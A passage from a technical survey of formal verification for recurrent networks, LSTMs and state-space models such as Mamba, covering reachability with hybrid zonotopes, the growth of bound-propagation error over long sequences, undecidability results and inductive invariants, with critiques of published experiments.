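| Recurrent part | Steps | With linear programmes | With quick estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 8 | 5 | 22 proofs, 0.10 s | 13 proofs, 0.01 s |
| One layer of 8 | 20 | 17 proofs, 10.6 s | 9 proofs, 0.07 s |
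| Two layers of 4 | 5 | 25 proofs, 0.07 s | 22 proofs, 0.02 s |
| Two layers of 4 | 20 | 21 proofs, 509 s | 12 proofs, 0.43 s |

For the network with two layers of four, quick estimates cut the time at 20 steps by a factor of more than 1,000 but lost nine of the 21 proofs. The slower option came to need a lot of computation even though it keeps only one set, because that set gains new coefficients and constraints at every step and each linear programme must include them all.

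### Hybrid zonotopes

A single hybrid zonotope can describe many separate pieces. Like a star set, it has a centre and directions with coefficients. Some coefficients vary continuously between −1 and 1, while others must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations link them. Each choice of values for the two-valued coefficients selects one piece, so ten such coefficients can describe up to 1,024 pieces.

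In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), each unstable ReLU adds one two-valued coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations to the description of the reachable set. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs up to the current step. Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region can still take exponential time, because the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer programme and may have to search through all the set's pieces.

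Zhang and Xu store pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to t steps later. These pairs show where the system can end up from a given set of starting states, and which starting states lead to a given unsafe region. When the method combines the previous hidden state with the current input, it keeps only combinations that come from the same starting state. This prevents the kind of mismatch between memory and environment described earlier for the robot in the corridor.

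They applied the method to two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four hidden neurons imitated the carts, and another with eight imitated their controller. By the fifth state in the sequence, the networks had updated their 12 hidden neurons four times, but only nine ReLUs in the whole computation were unstable. That left at most 2⁹ = 512 patterns, compared with 2⁴⁸ if all the hidden neurons had been unstable.

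The user can also limit the number of two-valued coefficients. The method ranks all unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangle, −lu/2, keeps those with the largest areas exact and relaxes the rest. With a limit of two instead of nine, the computed sets for the carts became visibly larger but still contained every reachable state. Raising the limit never makes the sets larger, so users can start with a low limit, which needs less computation, and raise it if the proof fails. Zhang and Xu report no running times, so it is unclear how much time this saves.

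### Sizes and horizons reached

Multiplying the number of recurrent neurons by the number of steps roughly measures the size of these exact computations. Akintunde and colleagues reached 16 neurons over 8 steps, or 128 neuron copies, and Zhang and Xu reached 48 copies. Hosseini and colleagues searched 20 neurons over 20 steps (400 copies) in the pendulum task, and completed proofs or found counterexamples for 64 neurons over 10 steps (640 copies) in Lunar Lander. Tran and colleagues also covered 20 steps exactly, but with a small network.

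Unrolling the layer of 128 neurons over 32 steps would produce 4,096 neuron copies, more than six times as many as for the Lunar Lander agent. The running time could grow by much more. For that agent, going from five steps to ten multiplied the fastest version's time by almost eight. If each further five steps did the same, 20 steps would take about seven hours and 32 steps about 40 days, even with no more neurons per step. A different network or a narrower input set could change this estimate a great deal, since unstable neurons account for most of the running time.

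The carts move in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the exact sets that Zhang and Xu computed cover 0.4 seconds of motion.

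## Why do fast approximate proofs weaken as the sequence grows?

Bound propagation avoids an exact solver's search through on/off cases. Interval arithmetic, one form of bound propagation, goes through a sequence once, so 100 steps take about ten times as long as ten. However, the bounds it computes tend to widen along the way, until they are too loose to prove anything.

Fast approximate proofs may weaken over longer sequences for either of two reasons. The verifier may overestimate the range of the hidden state, so that each step starts from limits that are already too wide. A better verifier can reduce this error. The network itself may also amplify small changes, in which case even exact limits would widen, and only a different network can reduce that.

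### How a constant error becomes a growing one

The small network that Hosseini and colleagues use as an example, which an exact solver handled easily in the previous section, shows how overestimates build up:

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and may change at every step. As the previous section showed, z is always 0, so it never comes near the limit of 2.

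Interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 1 for y₁ − y₂, because it does not track that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. The difference could reach 1 only if x₂ were 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second.

Each step adds 1 to the previous upper limit for z, so the error grows with the length of the run and the proof fails at the third step. Without the term z(t−1), which gives the network its memory, the upper limit would be 1 at every step, so the error would stay constant and the proof would always succeed.

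Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar decline on Lunar Lander, where they tested limits of 6°, 9° and 18° on the craft's angle. Bound propagation alone proved all three limits at the first and second steps, only the 6° limit at the third, and none from the fourth to the tenth. A proof of the 6° limit also proves the two looser ones, so the published table may contain an error at the third step.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

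Linear bounds keep more of the connection between y₁ and y₂. If the input v of a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line is

u(v − l) / (u − l).

The line is furthest above the ReLU at v = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For y₁, the input x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 and the largest gap is ½. As before, y₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Together these give

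y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½ − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2,

which is at most ½. The error per step is half as large as with intervals, but z still carries it forward.

| Step | Upper limit from intervals | Upper limit from lines | True value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Using lines, a verifier can prove that z is at most 2 for four steps instead of two. In this example, any method that adds a fixed error at each step eventually fails, though a smaller error delays the failure.

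Ko and colleagues used linear bounds in POPQORN, which they describe as the first method to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. It works backwards from the output, as it would in a feed-forward network, but goes through the time steps from last to first.

For a network with one hidden neuron, h(t) = ReLU(w h(t−1) + x(t)), a positive weight w and h(0) = 0, two steps give

h(2) ≤ s₂x(2) + s₂w s₁x(1) + s₂w d₁ + d₂,

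where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the upper lines and d₁ and d₂ their heights at zero. The error d₁ from the first step reaches the second multiplied by s₂w, and every further step multiplies it by another such factor. If these factors are below 1, old errors fade while new ones arrive. If they are above 1, the oldest errors grow the most.

The errors also compound, because the height of a line depends on l and u, which the verifier computes from its limits for earlier steps. A range from −1 to 1 gives a height of 0.5, while a range from −2 to 2 gives 1. An overestimate at one step therefore makes the line at the next step looser, even if the neuron's true range hasn't changed.

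### Products in LSTM gates

LSTMs are harder to bound because their gates multiply quantities that are both uncertain. Besides the hidden state h, an LSTM stores a cell state c, and it updates them as follows:

c(t) = σ(f) c(t−1) + σ(i) tanh(g)

h(t) = σ(o) tanh(c(t))

Here f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the current input and the previous hidden state. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The value σ(f) determines how much of the old cell state the network keeps, σ(i) how much new information it adds, and σ(o) how much of the result it passes on.

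A line can bound a ReLU, which has one input, but a linear bound on a product of two inputs has to be a plane. Suppose a gate u lies between 0 and 1 and a stored value v between −1 and 1. The product uv is 1 at the corner u = 1, v = 1 and 0 at the opposite corner, u = 0, v = −1. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so any plane that stays above the product is at least 0.5 high at the centre, where the product is 0. Similarly, any plane that stays below the product is at most −0.5 there.

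Even the best pair of planes therefore leaves a gap of 1 at the centre, which is half the product's range. Splitting the gate's range in two cuts the gap by half but doesn't close it, whereas splitting a ReLU's input range once, at zero, makes its bounds exact. Each LSTM unit contains three products per step.

The real functions are harder to bound than uv because σ and tanh are themselves curved. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, no formula gives the best planes for σ(x) tanh(y), so a verifier must find them numerically. Ko and colleagues do this by gradient-based optimisation at every such operation, which is slow. The later paper's tool, PROVER, calculates the product at sample points and uses a linear programme to find the plane that fits them most closely from below. This plane might rise above the true surface between the samples, so PROVER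 lowers it by the largest amount by which it does so. It finds the upper plane in the same way.

Even good planes may be too loose to prove a true property. The PROVER paper gives an example of a single LSTM cell with two hidden units and one input x between −1.2 and 1.2, where the goal is to prove that the second hidden value always exceeds the first. Direct calculation shows that the difference never falls below about 0.10, but the best planes give a lower limit of −0.11, so the proof fails after a single step.

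The planes closest to each surface are not always the best for a particular proof. PROVER therefore computes several valid planes for each operation and uses gradient descent to find a mixture that raises the lower limit on the difference. This proves the property for the example cell. However, the verifier has to repeat the search for each input it checks, since a mixture that suits one proof may not suit another.

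### Splitting the most influential neurons

A verifier can also remove errors by splitting neurons into cases. In the example with z, splitting y₁ at one step shows that y₁ − y₂ is never positive there, so that step no longer adds an error. The remaining steps still add ½ each, so after t steps with k of them split, the upper limit is (t − k)/2.

To prove that z is at most 2 after 32 steps, the verifier has to split at 28 of them. If it examines every combination separately, it has 2²⁸ cases to check, or about 270 million. In this example it could merge the cases after each step because they all lead to z = 0, but in a larger network they usually lead to different states.

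Lin and Hong measured how much a few splits can achieve. They trained plain recurrent networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and presented each image as a sequence of 8, 12, 24 or 32 parts. For each setting, they took 50 images and gradually increased the radius ε, within which every part of the image may vary, from 0.005 to 0.1. They first tried to certify each image using the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues. At the first radius where this failed, they tried again with splitting and counted the image as recovered if that succeeded.

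They chose the splits by estimating how much each hidden neuron contributed to the score of the image's class. Among the neurons whose input range crossed zero, they kept the five most influential and split them in order of time, since splitting a neuron at an early step also tightens the bounds at all later steps. They allowed at most 31 splits, the number in a full tree of five levels.

For networks with 64 hidden neurons, the basic method failed on all 50 images at some radius in every setting. Splitting recovered the following numbers of images.

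| Steps | ReLU network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed number of splits, which remove a smaller share of the total error as the sequence grows. The tanh networks have a further disadvantage because splitting a tanh tightens its bounds but doesn't make them exact.

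These numbers count how often splitting succeeds at the radius where the basic method first fails, not the share of images that the method can prove robust. That radius may be different for each image and each length. The proven radius of a recovered image might grow by only one increment of 0.001. If splitting doesn't recover an image, the bounds may be too loose or the image may not be robust at that radius, and the procedure can't distinguish between the two. When Tran and colleagues analysed their speaker-recognition network exactly, they found real counterexamples for almost half of the inputs at 20 steps.

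Longer sequences also allow a larger total disturbance, which complicates the comparison between lengths. The radius ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes in each part of the image separately. At the same ε, the total change, measured the same way, can therefore be twice as large over 32 parts as over eight. Lin and Hong also had to train a separate network for each length. The decline is consistent with accumulating relaxation error, but the larger permitted disturbances or differences between the networks could explain some of it.

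The weakening also isn't uniform. In ReLU networks with 16 hidden neurons, recovery fell from 24 images at 8 steps to 16 at 12, but was 18 at 32. A second data set contained pen strokes for handwritten digits, in sequences of 30 to 45 steps. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, recovery fell from 10 images at 30 steps to 3 at 45 with ReLU. With tanh, it fell from 9 at 30 steps to 2 at 40, then rose to 6 at 45.

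Lin and Hong also tested small LSTMs on images of handwritten digits. For tanh and σ, the best split point is not always zero, so they chose the point that left the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. The results below are for LSTMs with eight hidden units.

| Steps | Images on which the basic method failed | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 22 |
| 2 | 49 | 38 |
| 4 | 50 | 23 |
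| 7 | 50 | 15 |

Recovery rose from one step to two partly because more images failed the basic method and so could be recovered. It then fell, even though the longest sequence had only seven steps. Splitting always took longer than the basic method alone because the verifier has to recompute all later bounds for each case.

### When the network itself amplifies changes

Splitting and better planes cannot help if the true range of the output is too wide. Consider a hidden state with the linear update

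h(t) = a h(t−1) + x(t),

where each input may be off by up to 1. Interval arithmetic gives exact limits here, because nothing needs relaxing and there is only one hidden number. Everything then depends on the factor a.

| Factor a | Effect of one error of 1 after 100 more steps | Combined effect of 100 errors of 1 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | Just under 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 13,781 | 137,796 |

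With a factor of 0.9, the combined effect stays below 10 for a sequence of any length, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … adds up to 10. With a factor of 1.1, the output really can move by more than 100,000 over a long enough sequence, so a verifier should report a wide range.

The same factor controls how long an input affects the network. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.5% of that effect remains after 50 steps. A network that has to use a signal from 1,000 steps earlier therefore needs a factor very close to 1, or some other way to retain information. The alarm from the first section has a factor of 1 whenever its neuron is on, so it can accumulate readings indefinitely, but small errors also accumulate without limit.

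### Training a state-space model to contract

For a hidden state with several numbers, the update becomes x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t), where A and B are matrices and u(t) is the input. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses the largest row sum of A in place of the factor a. To calculate it, one adds up the absolute values in each row and takes the largest total. Let α be this number for A and β the same for B. If α is below 1 and each input coordinate may vary by up to δ, the error in any hidden number stays below

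δβ / (1 − α)

for every sequence length. To keep α below 1, Thapliyal adds a penalty to the training objective that is zero when α is at most 1 and grows in proportion to the excess.

He tested this on a toxic-comment classifier with only eight hidden numbers and 32 numbers per word, using comments of up to 64 words. The penalty reduced α from 1.091 to 0.999, which lowers the limit on the accumulated error over 64 steps from about 2,900δβ to about 62δβ. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments for which the decision provably stays the same.

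| Permitted change δ | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.0005 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 13% | 0% |

Thapliyal reports that accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as he strengthened the penalty. This may not hold for tasks that depend on distant inputs, because contraction makes earlier inputs lose their influence in a linear model. The results also varied widely between training runs. At δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation over three runs with the penalty was apparently 24 percentage points, larger than the 18-point difference between the two models.

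The permitted changes are small; 0.0001 is less than the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. Larger changes can quickly exceed the classifier's margin. Correctly classified toxic comments scored an average of only 0.14 above the threshold, while at δ = 0.001 the score could move by 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments.

Thapliyal describes the limits as exact because the model is linear, but they are exact only for a single step. Over several steps, a box around the hidden state can lose the relationship between its numbers, as it did for y₁ and y₂. Suppose each update rotates a state of two numbers by 45° and shrinks it by 20%:

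0.566 −0.566

0.566 0.566

The update moves every state closer to zero, but the absolute values in each row of its matrix sum to 1.13, so the contraction condition fails even though the model is not sensitive to initial errors. After 50 steps, the update has shrunk any initial error to about 0.001% of its size, while step-by-step interval arithmetic has multiplied its bound on that error by almost 500.

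Intervals don't always grow forever when a row sum exceeds 1, although Thapliyal treats 1 as an exact threshold. With the rows (0.5, 0.8) and (0, 0.5), the first sum is 1.3, but the interval bounds settle at finite values because the second number contracts on its own. For a fixed number of steps, a verifier can avoid the problem by calculating how each input affects the final output and adding up the absolute effects. This works because the model is linear and its matrices don't change.

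The experiments on sequence length also conflict. At δ = 0.0001, the share of certified comments for the model without the penalty reaches zero by 32 steps in one experiment but is still 42% at 64 steps in another. The bound doesn't depend on these experiments, but the conflict makes it unclear how much the penalty helps on longer texts. Thapliyal also trains a larger detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards, but the proof covers only the small linear classifier.

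### Selective state-space models

In Mamba, the factor that multiplies the hidden state depends on the input. This lets the model keep its memory at some steps and overwrite it at others, but it also means that perturbing the input changes both the new information and how much old memory the model keeps. The verifier therefore has to bound a product of two uncertain quantities, as in an LSTM.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, study a single number of the hidden state, which follows

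h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) c(t), with a(t) = e^(−λΔ(t)).

The model computes a target c(t) and a positive timescale Δ(t) from the input, while λ is fixed after training. A large Δ(t) moves the state almost all the way to the target, and a small one leaves it nearly unchanged. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target, so if the starting state and all targets lie between −M and M, every later state does too.

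Two runs can therefore never be more than 2M apart, but this limit is the same for a tiny disturbance as for a huge one. A useful robustness bound should shrink with the disturbance. The bound from an earlier analysis by Cao and co-workers does shrink, but the analysis measures the absolute change in Δ(t) at each step, so the bound grows in proportion to the sequence length unless Δ(t) has a positive lower limit. Mamba's formula for Δ(t) has no such limit in general. For one trained model, Humphries and Midgley could guarantee only that Δ(t) stays above about 10⁻²¹.

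They measure the relative change instead. Suppose λ = 1 and Δ(t) rises by 10%, from 0.01 to 0.011. The target's weight, 1 − a(t), then also rises by about 10%, from 0.00995 to 0.01094. A step that hardly moves the state can therefore add only a tiny error, however many such steps there are.

The theorem assumes that both runs start from the same state between −M and M, that the disturbed run's targets stay in that range, and that corresponding targets differ by at most η. The timescales may differ by a factor of at most e^ρ at each step. The two states then never differ by more than

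E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The proof shows that the difference after each step is at most a(t) times the previous difference plus (1 − a(t)) times E. This bound is again a weighted average, here of the previous difference and E, so a difference that starts at zero never exceeds E. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, E is about 0.21. Humphries and Midgley construct two runs whose difference comes close to 0.10 under the same conditions, so for small disturbances no bound that uses only M, η and ρ can be much smaller than E/2.

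The theorem shows how the bound for one number depends on sequence length, but a Mamba block contains many such numbers and several other layers. The researchers combined the theorem with worst-case limits for those layers and tested it on two small models that predict price changes from one day of stock-market orders. Each model had two blocks. One kept Δ(t) between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used Mamba's own formula. For the first model, a bound built on the earlier analysis was tighter than the researchers' bound for at most eight steps, and after 5,000 steps it was about 540 times as large. For the second, it was larger at every length and about 20,000 times as large after 5,000 steps.

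Attacks on the models suggest that most of the growth in the earlier bound was an artefact. As the sequence grew from 10 to 5,000 steps, the largest effect the attacks found grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the earlier bound without a lower limit on Δ(t) grew by a factor of at least 445. The attacks search heuristically, so the true sensitivity could be higher.

The new bound is still extremely loose, at about 300,000 to 3.2 million times the largest effect that the attacks found, depending on the block and the length. Most of this excess comes from requiring the bound to hold for every possible input. When Humphries and Midgley restricted the calculation to small changes around one recorded sequence, the bound was at most 12.7 times the largest effect found. This local bound is much more informative, but it has to be recomputed for every sequence.

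The theorem requires no change to training, so applying it does not reduce accuracy. Restricting Δ(t) to a fixed range might reduce it, but the experiments cannot show whether it does, because the researchers trained each model only once and kept versions from different stages of training.

The results cover only disturbances to the normalised input of a single block, so they don't yet bound how far the whole model's prediction can move. The theorem also requires a(t) to be a real number between 0 and 1, which excludes Mamba-3, whose state update uses complex numbers. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With the usual 32-bit numbers and an input change of one millionth, accumulated rounding errors could exceed the certified change in about half of the hidden numbers in one block of the model with restricted timescales, and in 61% of those in the other.

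## Can one proof cover runs of every length?

One proof can cover runs of every length if it identifies a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the network cannot leave in a single step. Such sets exist for some networks, and a few tools can find them. But no program can determine for every recurrent network whether all its runs stay safe, even with unlimited time and memory.

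### What no program can decide

As the first section explained, verifying a feed-forward ReLU network is NP-complete, so the search may be very slow, but it always ends because the network has a finite number of on/off patterns.

A recurrent network can read strings of any length, so its search has no such limit. Bollig proves that it is undecidable whether at least one string makes the network's output reach ½, which means that no program can answer this correctly for every recurrent network. The proof starts from a word puzzle that is also undecidable, Post's correspondence problem. Each letter has two translations into 0s and 1s, and the puzzle asks whether some word has the same translation both ways. For example:

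| Letter | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 110 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 101 |

The word ab is a solution, because 110 followed by 1 and 1 followed by 101 both give 1101. Other puzzles may need extremely long words or have no solution at all. The proof turns any such puzzle into a network in five steps:

1. A single number p can store a whole string. Start with p = 0 and replace p with (p + u)/2 for each new symbol u. The string 1101 produces 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875. In binary, the last value is 0.1011, which is the string written backwards. Different strings give different numbers as long as every translation starts with 1, and recoding 0 as 10 and 1 as 11 ensures this for any puzzle.
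2. A probabilistic finite automaton can compute p. This is an automaton that chooses its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. Two states are enough to make the probability of ending in the second one equal to p.
3. One such automaton for each translation gives two numbers, p₁ and p₂. A combined automaton accepts a word with probability a = ½(p₁ + 1 − p₂), which is exactly ½ when the two translations agree.
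4. A further automaton accepts with probability a(1 − a). This product never exceeds ¼ and reaches it only at a = ½, so the automaton reaches ¼ only on words that solve the puzzle.
5. A recurrent ReLU network can imitate the automaton by storing the probability of each state in a hidden neuron. Each neuron belongs to one letter and subtracts 1 when the network reads a different letter. Since a probability is at most 1, the ReLU then outputs 0. The output layer reaches ½ exactly when the acceptance probability reaches ¼.

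A program that could always tell whether the network's output ever reaches ½ could therefore solve every word puzzle, which no program can do. Bollig adds that most other non-trivial questions about recurrent networks are undecidable too.

Hosseini and colleagues find a similar boundary for agents that act in an environment. Their exact method can decide any requirement with a fixed horizon, but requirements with an unlimited "always", "eventually" or "until" are undecidable in general. Their proof uses a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action as the next observation. Even there, no program can decide for every agent whether the first number in its action will eventually exceed a given constant between 0 and 1.

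Hosseini and Lomuscio cite earlier work that found unlimited requirements undecidable for agents without memory as well. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues point out that the proof in the journal version of that work builds a function with jumps out of ReLUs. This is impossible, because any finite combination of ReLUs is continuous. The result probably still holds, since an environment that stores a feed-forward network's output and feeds it back makes the network and environment together behave like a recurrent network.

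### What the limit leaves open

Because the problem is undecidable, no single program can settle every case, but a verifier can still settle many of them and answer "unknown" for the rest. For example, a short argument settles the case of the alarm from the first section when its readings never exceed 0.5.

Proving an "always" requirement is also harder than refuting it. If a system can violate the requirement, the violation happens after a finite number of steps, so a verifier that checks one step, then two, then three will find it, given enough time. If the requirement holds, the same verifier runs forever because it has no way to prove that the requirement holds.

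Real computers seem to avoid this problem, because they store numbers with finite precision. Bollig's construction needs unlimited precision, since p gains a binary digit with every symbol. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so it soon loses the earliest symbols. A network on real hardware has a finite number of hidden states, which makes the question decidable. In a related case, which Bollig sets as an exercise, every hidden unit outputs only 0 or 1. A network with n such units has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so a program can explore them all, as it would the states of a finite automaton.

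Checking every state is practical for a network with one hidden 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. But 128 such numbers have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible combinations, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Finite precision removes the theoretical barrier, but a verifier still has to reason about large sets of states at once.

### Sets that no step can leave

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no single step can leave. If every state in the set is also safe, the system is safe forever, because it starts in the set and each step keeps it there. The verifier therefore only has to check single steps from states in the set, rather than whole runs.

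The small network from the previous two sections has such a set. Its output is

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0,

where, as those sections showed, y₁ never exceeds y₂. If z is 0 before a step, the ReLU receives a number that is at most 0, and z is 0 afterwards. The set that contains only z = 0 is therefore an inductive invariant, and it proves that z stays below 2 in runs of any length.

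Checking the single step still requires a fairly precise verifier. Interval arithmetic allows y₁ − y₂ to be as high as 1, so it can't confirm that a step from z = 0 stays in the set, and the proof fails even though the set is correct.

Many true requirements are not inductive on their own. In the vehicle's network from the third section, each reading x moves the hidden number p halfway towards x and q halfway towards 1 − x. The rule was that p and q must never both exceed 0.6. The state p = 0.6, q = 1 satisfies this rule, but a reading of 0.65 changes it to p = 0.625, q = 0.675, which breaks the rule. A verifier that checks one step from every state allowed by the rule will report this as a failure. The network can never be in that first state, because p + q is always 1. The check succeeds if the verifier adds this equation to the rule, but a person or a program has to find the equation first.

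The bound for Mamba in the previous section also depends on an inductive invariant, which is that no step can raise the difference between two runs above E.

### Guessing a bound for each memory unit

Jacoby and colleagues automate the search by restricting what the program may guess. For each memory unit, which stores a hidden neuron's previous value, they add time as an input t and guess that the stored value before step t lies between two straight lines:

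αₗ(t − 1) ≤ stored value ≤ αᵤ(t − 1).

Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks, then answers two queries. The first is whether a stored value that lies between the lines before a step must still lie between them one step later. If it must, the second is whether the network can violate the property when the stored value is treated as an ordinary input between those lines. The network in these queries has only one more neuron than the original, for the input t, however many steps the proof covers.

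Suppose the alarm's readings lie between 0 and 0.7, and we want to prove that it stays silent for four steps. With αᵤ = 0.1, the guess is false, because a single reading of 0.7 raises the hidden state to 0.2. With αᵤ = 0.4, the guess is true but too weak to prove this, because it allows a hidden state of 1.2 before the fourth step, and the threshold is 1. The program raises αᵤ when the first query fails and lowers it when the second query fails, halving the remaining range each time. Any value from 0.2 to 0.26 gives a proof.

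Layers with several memory units are harder because the units feed into one another. Raising one unit's upper line may invalidate the line for its neighbour. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer solver to find lines that hold for the whole layer together. This solver must consider every time step, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the slowest part of their experiments. The tool spent 85% of its time using Marabou to check whether its guesses were true.

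The method was compared with unrolling on a small speaker-recognition network. For a sequence of 180 steps, it finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, had not finished after 24 hours. On shorter sequences, both reported proofs for every query.

Those proofs should be treated with some caution, because Tran and colleagues later found counterexamples for some of the same inputs. Jacoby's queries cover only whether the speaker with the second-highest score can overtake the winner. The results are compatible if some other speaker overtakes the winner in the counterexamples, but otherwise at least one of the tools is wrong.

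The main experiment used six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons but only two to eight memory units in each recurrent layer. The inputs could vary by 0.01, and the sequences had between 2 and 20 steps.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Queries | 2,850 |
| Proofs | 1,919 (67%) |
| Inconclusive | 931 |
| Median time | 5.4 s |
| Longest time | 5,701 s |

In the inconclusive cases, the network may not be robust, or the straight lines may be too loose. The tool generally proved fewer properties as the sequences grew, and Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the lines. Both lines must start at 0 when t = 1 and have a constant slope, but the stored values usually change little over time. Suppose a hidden neuron jumps to 0.5 at the first step and then stays there. The upper line must rise by at least 0.5 per step to include that jump, so it allows a value of 50 before step 101.

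A constant limit of 0.5 would be far tighter here and hold for runs of any length, but the template can't express any constant except 0. A line that keeps rising eventually passes any threshold, so each proof covers only the number of steps the user specified. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that the method needs more expressive templates, which are harder to search and may not be supported by feed-forward verifiers.

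### Searching from below and from above

Hosseini and Lomuscio describe what they call the first sound method for verifying "always" requirements for a recurrent agent in an environment. It tests whether the safe set itself is one that the system can't leave. It computes every action the agent could take after any sequence of observations from the safe set, then checks whether any of these actions can lead out of it.

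Taken literally, this check combines every action with every safe state. For example, suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line and steers left only when it is right of the line. The check would also consider steering left when the aircraft is 10 metres to the left, so it would fail. The three-page paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often the method succeeds.

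Hosseini and colleagues track the environment and the hidden state together and look for a suitable set of states in two ways. One search starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the states that the system can reach in one more step. If a step adds nothing, the search has found the smallest inductive invariant. The other search starts with all conceivable states and computes where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on. It stops when all the remaining states are safe. Meanwhile, the first search has checked the early steps of the real runs.

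The aircraft from the fourth section illustrates both. At each step, the controller halves the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the wind then moves the aircraft by up to 0.5 metres. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line and can never be more than 10 metres away. The table gives the largest distance, in metres, that each search allows.

| Step | Search from below | Search from above |
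|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 2.125 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1.5625 |

If the aircraft must always stay within 2 metres of the line, the search from above succeeds after four steps. The search from below would never finish alone, because every step adds a little more distance. If the limit is exactly 1 metre, neither search finishes, because the numbers approach 1 from both sides but never reach it. The set of positions within 1 metre passes the one-step check immediately, as the fourth section showed. A program that guesses sets, as Jacoby's does, could find this proof if its template included constant limits.

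### Loops that never reach the goal

A run that has not yet reached its goal does not by itself refute an "eventually" requirement, because the system may still reach the goal after the last step checked. But if the run returns to an earlier state, with the same environment and the same hidden state, without having reached the goal, it can repeat that loop forever and never reach the goal. Such a run is called a lasso, because it is a path that leads into a loop.

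Lasso search needs exact sets of states, because over-approximate sets may appear to contain a loop through states that never occur. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use it only with their exact solver.

The printed procedure still has a gap. It looks for a state that the system can reach at two different times, without checking that the same run visits it twice. Suppose a robot starts two or three steps from its goal and moves one step closer each time. It could be two steps away at the start, or after one move if it started three steps away. The procedure would report a loop, although every run reaches the goal. The accompanying proof describes a genuine lasso, in which a single run returns to an earlier state, so the program itself may perform the right check. The refutations it reports are reliable only if it does.

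The methods complement one another, as this table shows for three types of requirement.

| Method | Always safe | Eventually reaches the goal | One condition until another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking up to a fixed horizon | Can refute | Can prove | Can prove or refute |
| Lasso search | Neither | Can refute | Can refute |
| Inductive invariant | Can prove | Can refute | Can refute |

An invariant that contains no goal state refutes "eventually", because the system never reaches the goal. To prove that a system reaches a region and stays there, a verifier can combine two of the methods by finding a set inside the region that no step can leave, and then a horizon by which every run has entered that set. Any of the methods may end without an answer.

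### Results for the cart and the pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues tested the search for invariants on Cart Pole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre forever, and the pole's angle had to stay below 4.5°, 6°, 9° or 18°. They limited the search to nine steps and 10,000 seconds.

| Recurrent part of the agent | Outcome | Time per limit |
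|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 neurons | Violates all four limits | 2.0–2.7 s |
| Two layers of 16 neurons | Keeps the pole balanced indefinitely | 5.3–11.7 s |
| One layer of 32 neurons | Proof for 4.5°; two of the other searches timed out | 41 s for the proof |

The two larger agents have the same number of recurrent neurons, so size alone doesn't explain why one was so much harder to verify. The results for the single layer of 32 are also hard to reconcile with the method. A proof for 4.5° also covers the three looser limits. According to the paper, the 4.5° proof used the smallest invariant, which doesn't depend on the limit. The search from below should therefore have ended at the same step for every limit, yet it timed out for 6° and 18° and took 7,571 seconds for 9°.

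The successful proofs still improve on fixed-horizon proofs because they hold however long the agent runs. They cover runs that start with the cart in the centre and the pole upright, and they depend on the approximated physics and the one-sided angle formula mentioned in the fourth section.

The researchers tried to prove the "eventually" requirement in the pendulum task from the fifth section by checking fixed horizons, and to refute it by searching for lassos. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. For the strictest version, the search took 183 seconds with ten recurrent neurons in one layer, but more than 30 times as long with twenty.

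### Certificates learned together with a controller

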